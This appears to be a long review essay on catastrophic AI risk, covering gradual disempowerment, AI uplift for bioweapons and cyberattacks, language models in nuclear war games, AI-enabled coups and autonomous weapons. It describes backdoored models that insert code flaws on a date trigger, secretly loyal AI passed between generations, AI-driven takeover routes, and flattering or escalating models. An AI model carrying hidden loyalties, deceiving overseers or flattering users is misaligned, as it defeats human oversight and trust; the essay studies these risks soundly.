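Some governments can already do without most of their people's work because their money comes from oil. The resource curse is economists' term for the proposition that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse in the long run than countries without them. Krugman calls this idea familiar but controversial. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to have a similar effect on rich countries.

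Some writers think that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A state that taxes wages gains from good schools, because educated workers earn more. A state that sells oil needs only enough trained people to get the oil to port. AI that replaces workers would put every government in the oil state's position. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for them.

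Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They think the curse is taking hold if rich countries' budgets come to depend on AI companies as heavily as Norway's and Saudi Arabia's depend on oil.

They also explain who would buy the output when few people earn wages, a question Citrini's memo left open. Owners can trade land, energy, computing power and robots with one another and use them for their own projects, such as settling Mars. Much of the economy could then grow without ordinary consumers. This makes a displacement spiral less likely but leaves most people with no more influence than before.

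Some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway, by contrast, did well because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person.

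Norway's record is encouraging for other rich democracies, which also have working institutions before the money arrives. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the political curse may exist only in certain periods, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s, or only in certain places. Resource money helped the United States and Canada industrialize, and both stayed democratic.

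Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and pumping it takes some workers. AI keeps improving and, with robots, could replace workers, officials and soldiers. Surveillance and cheap armed drones could also free rulers from the fear of revolt that helped the people of Oman. This claim can't be tested against the history of oil, because no oil state has been able to do without soldiers.

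### When smaller harms add up

In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, institutions keep functioning but no longer serve people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slow path on which institutions break down. Kasirzadeh calls an abrupt event, such as an attack by a superintelligence, a decisive risk. An accumulative risk builds up as smaller harms weaken society, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

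Her illustration takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Personalized propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, governments monitor everyone, and hackers get into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

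Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites Covid, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid is good evidence of how far a disaster can spread but provides little evidence about whether survivors could rebuild, and most economies recovered within a few years. For the collapse to be irreversible, the wars at the end of her scenario would have to destroy what survivors would need to rebuild.

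Bales describes a similar danger under milder assumptions. In his model no single actor dominates the world at the start, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has limitless ambitions. AI still causes what he calls a polycrisis, in which several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, do much more damage together than they would separately.

The harms compound because they weaken society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which destabilizes governments and makes them worse at handling other problems. Emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can retreat to private clinics and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to. Disinformation makes it hard even to agree on what has gone wrong.

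Bales sees three ways gradual loss of human influence could become an existential catastrophe. The people with the best AI might gain so much power that nobody could remove them. Competing groups might hand over so many decisions that AI systems end up running society, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Or an AI might succeed in a sudden takeover because the gradual loss had already given it much of the power it needed and left society in no condition to stop it.

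He claims only that such a crisis is plausible enough to study, much as NASA studies how a mission might fail. He concentrates on interactions that make things worse, but grants in a footnote that others could help, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. His model can't show how likely a catastrophe is unless it also accounts for those helpful effects.

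### How the path could end in deaths

Kulveit and colleagues warn that people with too little influence might be unable even to feed themselves. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a story in which that happens in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They call it unintentional omnicide because almost everyone dies even though nobody aimed to kill humanity.

The story begins in 2026 with language models handling business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027 and do people's laundry, accounts and deliveries. Many owners come to see their robots as friends, and by 2028 or 2029 the public is debating whether robots are conscious. More and more jurisdictions grant some robots legal rights. Politicians promise to do whatever their AI advisers recommend, and measurable economic results improve. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons. They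 soon do nearly all valuable work, buy most of what the economy produces, and outnumber human voters.

In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing crops. Pollution that is harmless to machines also rises in some places, but most of the deaths are from hunger. Machines also kill people who protest violently, and those deaths are hard to call "unintentional". Most of the remaining humans die within a few years after farming stops worldwide.

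Markets have let people starve before. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, merchants exported food while people who couldn't pay for it died. But Critch and Tsimerman's scenario requires this to happen everywhere, which relies heavily on a change in the law. If robots can't own property or vote, the solar panels and their income still belong to people. Even if there were only a few thousand rich owners, they would want to eat and could easily afford some farms, so billions might die but humanity would not go extinct. Davidson has looked for strong incentives to stop producing food and isn't convinced they exist.

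Critch and Tsimerman present the story as something to prevent, not as inevitable. They leave out the slower possibility that humanity could go extinct through falling birth rates, without anyone going hungry.

### Whether people could change course

Davidson's main objection is that humans own the machines. If wages disappear, the income goes to people who own capital, and they can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. People with money also decide which cultural products succeed. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people, which he considers a serious but separate danger. His rough guess is that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

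He also doubts that the presidents of the United States and China and a few company heads would let themselves lose power. There are only dozens of such leaders, and truthful AI could warn them and help them reach an agreement. He adds that a gradual problem gives people time to study and correct it, whereas a coup may not.

In reply, Kulveit argued that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and kings once had a large say in what its predecessors collected and how the money was spent, but today the king has almost none. Another participant objected that British kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown before later monarchs gave way peacefully. Although the kings lost, their resistance supports Davidson's view that powerful people fight to keep their position.

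Ownership also protects people only as long as a state enforces it. A worker who loses all their savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on shares or government payments has no other income if they lose them. And most people own little capital. Davidson's objection is a convincing argument that some humans would keep power, but a weak one that most people would.

Davidson then made the best case he could for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and so do several blocs of countries. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them, so companies stop offering ones that tell unwelcome truths. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they already do, such as the idea that AI deserves to inherit the world. To keep up, they use somewhat misaligned AI systems that don't seek power but spend more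 than 99% of what they produce on their own aims. He still thinks cultural change on that scale is unlikely.

Reversing course might also be too expensive. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, an organization can keep the legal right and the physical ability to switch off an AI system but have no other way to do the work. Backup systems, staff who keep their skills and tested plans for switching over would lower the cost. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise costs so much that no institution would choose it over AI. The idea is speculative, and the paper does not say where the threshold lies. The paper also warns that formal channels for objecting to AI decisions could backfire by making institutions look accountable while they delegate even more.

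*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) argues that the public would not stay passive for that long. It criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes matters worse but omitting feedback that restrains it. English textile workers resisted mechanization by smashing power looms in 1811–12, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have struck for rules on AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data.

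People also act on what they expect, as when a rumor starts a run on a healthy bank. Fear of superintelligence could therefore cause an upheaval before superintelligence exists, which could redirect or stop its development. Jedlička calls this a social singularity. The conflict could divide societies, since some people may grow attached to AI companions and defend them while others resent being managed by machines. Countries would also respond differently, because the European Union has stronger job protections than the United States and China's government has tighter control over companies. Humans would lose influence worldwide only if every major country went the same way, or if the ones that held back fell too far behind to matter.

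Jedlička's critique somewhat overstates what the earlier papers leave out. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and treats the limits of stabilizing feedback as an open question. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI-backed security forces to contain it. Jedlička's examples also show that resistance can fail. The textile workers did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička accepts that crushing an uprising may strengthen a government. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them.

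The timing of resistance would therefore matter a great deal. Screenwriters won concessions in 2023 because the studios needed their scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers will have less of this leverage as AI takes over their work, and governments will find it easier to ignore elections once machines replace police and soldiers. Davidson is probably right that people will understand the problem better as it develops, but they may have much less bargaining power by then.

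## Pandemic, nuclear war and infrastructure attack by people using AI

In some scenarios, people start the disaster, deliberately or by mistake, and AI makes them more capable. According to Claims Journal, many AI researchers worry less about AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity than about people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries. Such a disaster could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

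Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that causing mass destruction used to take a team of experts and a lot of money, but that one determined person with AI might manage without them. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, considers bioweapons and cyberattacks the most dangerous AI-assisted weapons in the near term, partly because much of the work happens on a computer. Martin ranks war as the biggest threat overall, since new technologies have often been used for destruction in wars, but describes these ratings as initial intuition.

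### What AI changes for someone making a pathogen

To start a pandemic on purpose, someone would have to choose a pathogen, obtain the materials, produce a working version in a laboratory and release it so that it spread. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, expects AI to help first with knowledge. Chatbots can search the scientific literature, explain procedures and suggest why an experiment failed, which used to require long experience or a willing expert. Anthropic thinks an AI assistant could be more useful than a search engine because the internet is full of contradictory advice and a web page can't answer questions halfway through an unfamiliar procedure.

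The Belfer Center's greatest long-term concern is pathogens designed with AI. Eisenpress describes a chemical precedent in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, many of them predicted to be deadlier than any existing chemical weapon. But these designs would still have to be turned into weapons, and poisons don't spread from person to person. A newer concern is AI agents that can operate specialized biology software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that the combination may have abilities that testers miss if they examine the agent and the software separately.

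AI is less help with materials, laboratory skill and delivery. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its several attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths. In 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. The cult's failures with anthrax and botulinum toxin show that money and scientific training were not enough, though good advice might have corrected some of its mistakes.

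### What happened when beginners used AI

Two studies from February 2026 measured how much AI helps beginners, one with problems on a computer and the other in a real laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners using AI with beginners using only the internet on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between the two conditions, while another 47, who could program, typically did one long task each under one of them. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts without AI were available for four of the problem sets, and beginners with AI did better than the experts on three of them, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI systems often scored higher alone than when a beginner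 was using them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the systems' safeguards.

The laboratory results were much less dramatic. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience for eight weeks in summer 2025. They randomly gave about half the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters off, while the others had only the internet. Together, the tasks imitated the production of a virus, though the researchers chose one that doesn't cause disease. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

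AI did seem to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the people with AI kept cells growing, against 55% of the others, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI reduces the chance of success. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

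The models often suggested the wrong materials, and beginners can't easily spot the mistake. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Many beginners could therefore get good answers from AI without being able to use them in the lab.

The laboratory trial is the better evidence of what beginners could do in mid-2025, though it probably overstates what they could do. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to obtain materials or carry out the whole project. But AI has improved a great deal since then, and the researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Neither study tested trained biologists, who already have laboratory skills and might benefit more from expert advice.

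### The scientists whom Anthropic blocked

Trained biologists are the main concern in the biology cases that Anthropic made public on September 10, 2026. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's 2025 models were far from able to give an expert meaningful help with dangerous research. The company therefore aimed its safeguards mostly at stopping novices from recreating known bioweapons, but its newer models are more capable.

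McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts within 30 days that might be cause for concern. The company described five cases, all involving working scientists, on subjects including bird flu, the family of viruses that causes smallpox, and venoms. In May, one scientist asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The proposal involved making the virus more transmissible and dangerous, and Anthropic blocked the request, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Such experiments, known as gain-of-function research, can also help scientists develop vaccines.

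Anthropic banned the accounts but could not tell whether anyone meant harm. The scientists had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. That is suspicious, although researchers in countries where Claude is unavailable have an ordinary reason to hide their location. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that the company withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, so outsiders can't check its account. The cases are good evidence that some trained people want AI's help with risky research, but they don't show that anyone was close to having a weapon. Even well-intentioned work like this could cause an outbreak if a modified virus escaped the laboratory.

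### Launching weapons and advising the people who can

An AI system could launch nuclear weapons only if a government connected it to the launch system or if it broke into that system. RAND thinks present safeguards prevent such a break-in. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use the weapons.

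These commitments don't specify what information reaches the humans. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. If an AI system had combined the satellite data with other signals into a single high-confidence warning, Petrov might have found it harder to doubt. Faster systems could also leave less time to check. Eisenpress compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms briefly wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market, although nobody on Wall Street wanted that. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, whereas share prices recovered most of their losses the same day.

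Leaders with accurate information might also start a war. Martin suggests that AI could make the future look all-or-nothing to rival powers. A government that believed its enemy would soon have an unbeatable military advantage might attack while it still had a chance. AI would help cause such a war without advising anyone or controlling any weapon.

### War games with language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave as national leaders in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their real one, so they could bluff. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to imitate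 an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and simulated accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice, after it had already chosen extreme actions. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks, and no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

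The design of the games had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The rules also rewarded aggression, because a side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent and won the game if it gained enough. No humans played under the same rules, so the results don't show how much more aggressive the models were than people would have been. Payne does cite an earlier study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

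Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and considers 21 games too few for firm statistics. The 95% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. A more useful finding is that a model may seem restrained in one test but become very aggressive when the framing changes.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, got a much lower rate of nuclear use with a different method. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Threats to use them were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

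Some of the difference between the two studies arises because players in Payne's games had many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it at least once. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from rules that rewarded escalation and from players reacting to each other's attacks.

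Jensen and colleagues also found that the advice was unreliable. They asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, an inconsistency that an official who asked only once would not see. The models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but only 10% when advising the United States, although some differences between countries may reflect their real military doctrines.

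Both studies measured what models choose, but neither tested whether the models' advice changes what a human leader does. If people keep control of the weapons, the danger depends on how much they trust the advice. A president might ignore a chatbot that recommends a nuclear threat, or might see the threat as one of three options in an aide's briefing without knowing that a chatbot recommended it.

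### From stolen data to a long blackout

A cyberattack would be a catastrophe if it cut off essentials such as electricity and clean water over a wide area for months. Attacks so far have been much smaller. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand.

AI is already doing much of the work in ordinary cyberattacks. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rewrote it until it went undetected. In another case, criminals went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Attackers who targeted an energy company claimed they could control the charging of electric cars at customers' homes. "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated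 attackers," Anthropic writes. But people still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. They mostly wanted secrets or money, and none of these attacks caused a blackout.

Except for one case in which someone copied a model's abilities, the misuse in the report did not involve Anthropic's strongest models. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their own software. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing a program that exploits it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

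The model's advantage in finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 notable organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they may have searched harder because Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

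Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. One of these simulations, Cooling Tower, involves industrial control systems, which run power stations and waterworks. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and that no other model succeeded. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, Quinn reported on the technology site Digit. Not every utility is well defended, since many have old equipment they can't easily switch off to update.

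Finding more flaws doesn't automatically lead to more damage, because attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, though this helps only if they repair them before attackers get in. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos Preview became widely available, organizations would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

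To attack a whole country, hackers would have to get into many separate utilities and keep engineers from restoring service. Shared software makes this easier. In 2017 malware aimed at Ukraine spread through company networks around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage. Martin imagines a worse case, in which hackers working for a rogue state release a virus that spreads through AI systems in banking, health care and defense. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services, and recovery is slow because the virus also exploits a flaw in computer chips. A country could recover even from this, unless it led to something worse, such as a war.

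### Who would want to do it

Very few people want to kill millions of strangers. Scientists who could make a dangerous pathogen usually have careers and families to lose, and a contagious disease might kill the attacker's own side too. Criminals who attack computer networks need victims who can still pay. Governments with the best hackers and weapons also have the most to lose from retaliation. Even a group willing to use a biological weapon may have a limited aim. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts how the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in 1984 to keep people from voting in a local election. More than 700 people fell ill, but nobody died.

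The usual reply is that one capable group may be enough, because an infectious disease spreads by itself once released. Aum Shinrikyo shows that a group can want mass death and recruit scientists. *How to solve AI biosecurity* quotes Amodei's view that AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out a large biological attack.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in a million would try to release a deadly pathogen if they had the ability. If 30,000 people have it, probably none of them would try. If AI gives it to 30 million people, about 30 would. If each had a 1% chance of succeeding, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.3, but even one could do enormous damage. This estimate depends heavily on how many people AI makes capable, and the laboratory trial suggests that in 2025 it was not giving many beginners the skills of a virologist.

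The reply is less convincing for infrastructure attacks and nuclear war. One criminal group would struggle to black out a country for months, and a small group can't normally fire a nuclear missile. But nuclear war could start without anyone wanting mass death, because frightened leaders might launch if they believed an attack was already on its way.

AI companies can reduce the danger from small groups by watching what their users ask and banning suspicious accounts. But that doesn't stop people who run a model on their own computers. One of the weapons researchers Anthropic banned was already using a second model on an internal network. Governments might respond by monitoring laboratories, computers and private messages much more closely. Martin accepts that some of this surveillance could be necessary, but warns that a state could gradually extend it to other purposes and use it to establish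 a permanent dictatorship.

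## Robots that kill on human orders, and the seizure of power

Coups, massacres and dictatorships have always needed many people, some of whom refuse, leak the plan or change sides. If machines replaced the soldiers, police and officials, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation. This is the nearest and most literal version of the "genocidal robots" in public debate. The robots kill on a person's orders, whereas in other scenarios a misaligned AI commands them.

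### When soldiers refuse

On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers stalled, and within hours lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office and, in its ruling, attributed the quick vote partly to the reluctance of soldiers and police. In Moscow in August 1991, a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.

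Refusal has been a weaker protection against massacres. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, but other commanders obeyed, and their soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. In July 1942 a German police battalion of about 500 men was ordered to shoot Jewish women, children and old people in the Polish village of Józefów. Their commander offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to it, and only about a dozen accepted straight away. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates that around 200,000 people took part in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda.

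Obedient machines would therefore remove a strong obstacle to a coup but a weaker one to genocide, since past regimes found enough willing killers. The machines could still make genocide easier. Shooting civilians at close range distressed many German killers, which was one reason the Nazi leadership turned to gas. Human killers may also warn victims or testify afterwards.

The laws of war rely on human responsibility too. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that a commander stays accountable for the use of force and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable". But a commander who sends out thousands of machines could blame any massacre on a malfunction, and that claim might be hard to disprove in court.

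### How a small group could take over a country

Davidson, who doubted that well-aligned AI would leave all humans without power, worries much more that a few people will take power from everyone else. In April 2025 he published *AI-Enabled Coups* with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, colleagues at the research organization Forethought. They think that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could seize power, even in an established democracy, by using AI systems that surpass the best human experts in skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

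The AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) starts with how coups happen without AI. The political scientist Naunihal Singh has compared a military coup to a coordination game. Most officers want to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to make success look certain, often by seizing the national broadcaster. Plotters with a force of loyal machines would have fewer officers to convince.

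Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. The most overt is to replace people with AI systems that obey one leader. The systems would have to be able to do the work of soldiers or officials, and the leader would need the authority to decide whom they obey. Legislators, judges and senior officers would have to allow it, which they might do if a rival country were building robot forces and safeguards seemed to cause delay. A president could also start with the civil service, using AI officials to monitor opponents, censor the press and prepare prosecutions without leaks. The president could then dismantle democracy before any robot soldiers existed.

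Another route to seizing power is an AI system with a hidden loyalty, like a human spy. Suppose that AI systems do most of the research at a company and answer only to its chief executive, who tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal as well. Each generation passes the loyalty on, and eventually the army buys a system descended from them. The system passes every test and follows lawful orders until the executive gives a signal. This plan works only if the executive controls training, very few people witness it, inspectors miss the loyalty, later training doesn't remove it, and the army depends heavily on AI from one source.

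Some laboratory evidence supports part of this. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The experiment shows that testing and retraining can fail. It does not show that anyone could build a secretly loyal army, because reacting to a date is far simpler than hiding a loyalty for years, recognizing the right moment and carrying out a complicated plan.

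The third route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have far more capable AI than anyone else and use it to hack military systems, design new weapons or plan a takeover. They would need a large lead, which recursive self-improvement might create, and enough secrecy to use it before anyone intervened. They would also need physical force, which they could get by taking control of existing weapons or building their own.

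A coup might not take a huge robot army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a few battalions, each of several hundred soldiers, have been enough in the past when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Robots making up a small part of a country's military could therefore be dangerous if they were in the capital and the human units hesitated to intervene.

Proposed remedies include audits for hidden loyalties, wider access to the strongest models, several independent suppliers for military AI, and AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. Such systems could be more dependable than conscripts, who may obey because their families are threatened. But this protection would end if any one person could change what the systems refuse to do.

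### What autonomous weapons do in 2026

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. Most attack drones in current wars are only partly autonomous. For example, a pilot may choose a vehicle on a screen and let software steer the last part of the flight. According to NPR, people remained in control as of November, "albeit very remotely". Such drones can already kill on a large scale, and the United Nations attributes 80% of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that forces have in a few instances used drones able to strike independently, but have not rolled them out widely.

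On July 6, a small Russian drone that was apparently heading for a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators think they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a computing module made by Nvidia and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage. This suggests that AI may have chosen the target, but the same kind of software could help a drone follow a target that a pilot had already picked, and the investigators work for one side in the war.

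Ukraine may have tried something similar earlier. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) summarizes a New Scientist article in which developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described a trial near Bakhmut about two years before. Once the drones entered a chosen area, they lost contact with their operators, then looked for targets and attacked on their own. The developers say destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers were in the area afterwards. Ukraine has not widely adopted the technology.

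An older case from Libya is still in dispute. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces allied with the Libyan government had used drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to hunt retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the weapons as able to attack without a data link to an operator, but it didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anyone. Some news outlets nevertheless reported the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer said that an operator must select the target. Outsiders usually can't tell from an attack whether a person or a program chose the target, so a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to enforce.

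Armies have a strong reason to automate more. Jamming can cut the radio link between a pilot and a drone, but a drone that recognizes its own target can still finish the attack. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that such incentives will remove humans from targeting entirely. The United States is also reorganizing its forces and plans to open an Autonomous Warfare Command late in 2027 to advance robotic and autonomous capabilities across the services, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*. In early December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners now had deadlines.

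Humanoid robots, the usual image of a robot army, have had almost no military role so far. The American startup Foundation sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in 2026 for trials in reconnaissance and non-combat logistics. According to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), the MK-1 had limited battery life and little protection from dust and damp, and it couldn't carry heavy loads. The trials showed that field robots need stronger joints and must be able to get up after a fall. The new MK2 can carry 91 kilograms, and Foundation plans to start early production in 2027.

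*These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Foundation also has a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid soldiers. The company wants people to keep the final decision on using force but doesn't rule out armed versions for the US military. In October, it was late paying some wages. Euronews' *Гуманоидные роботы могут выйти на поле боя уже в 2027* (2026) reports that humanoids could reach the battlefield in 2027, but that forecast comes from a firm testing them. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects cost and technical limits to favor simpler machines on wheels. A ruler could use flying drones to shoot at a crowd, but would need machines with hands to search houses, guard prisoners and repair the other machines.

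### The UN talks

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to start negotiating binding rules by the end of 2026. A conference in Geneva ended on November 21 without a commitment to do so. Members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, which might or might not be binding. A group of government experts will report in 2028.

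*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an advocacy group's account, reports that a clear majority had backed a binding protocol earlier in the week. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final text contained neither. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

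Even a strong treaty might do little to prevent a coup. The convention covers armed conflict, not the policing of protests. And a rule that a human must approve each attack doesn't set a minimum number of humans. One officer could approve targets for a thousand drones and satisfy the rule. Plotters would then have to win over only that officer, whereas any of a thousand soldiers with rifles might refuse to fire.

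### Massacre, permanent dictatorship and extinction

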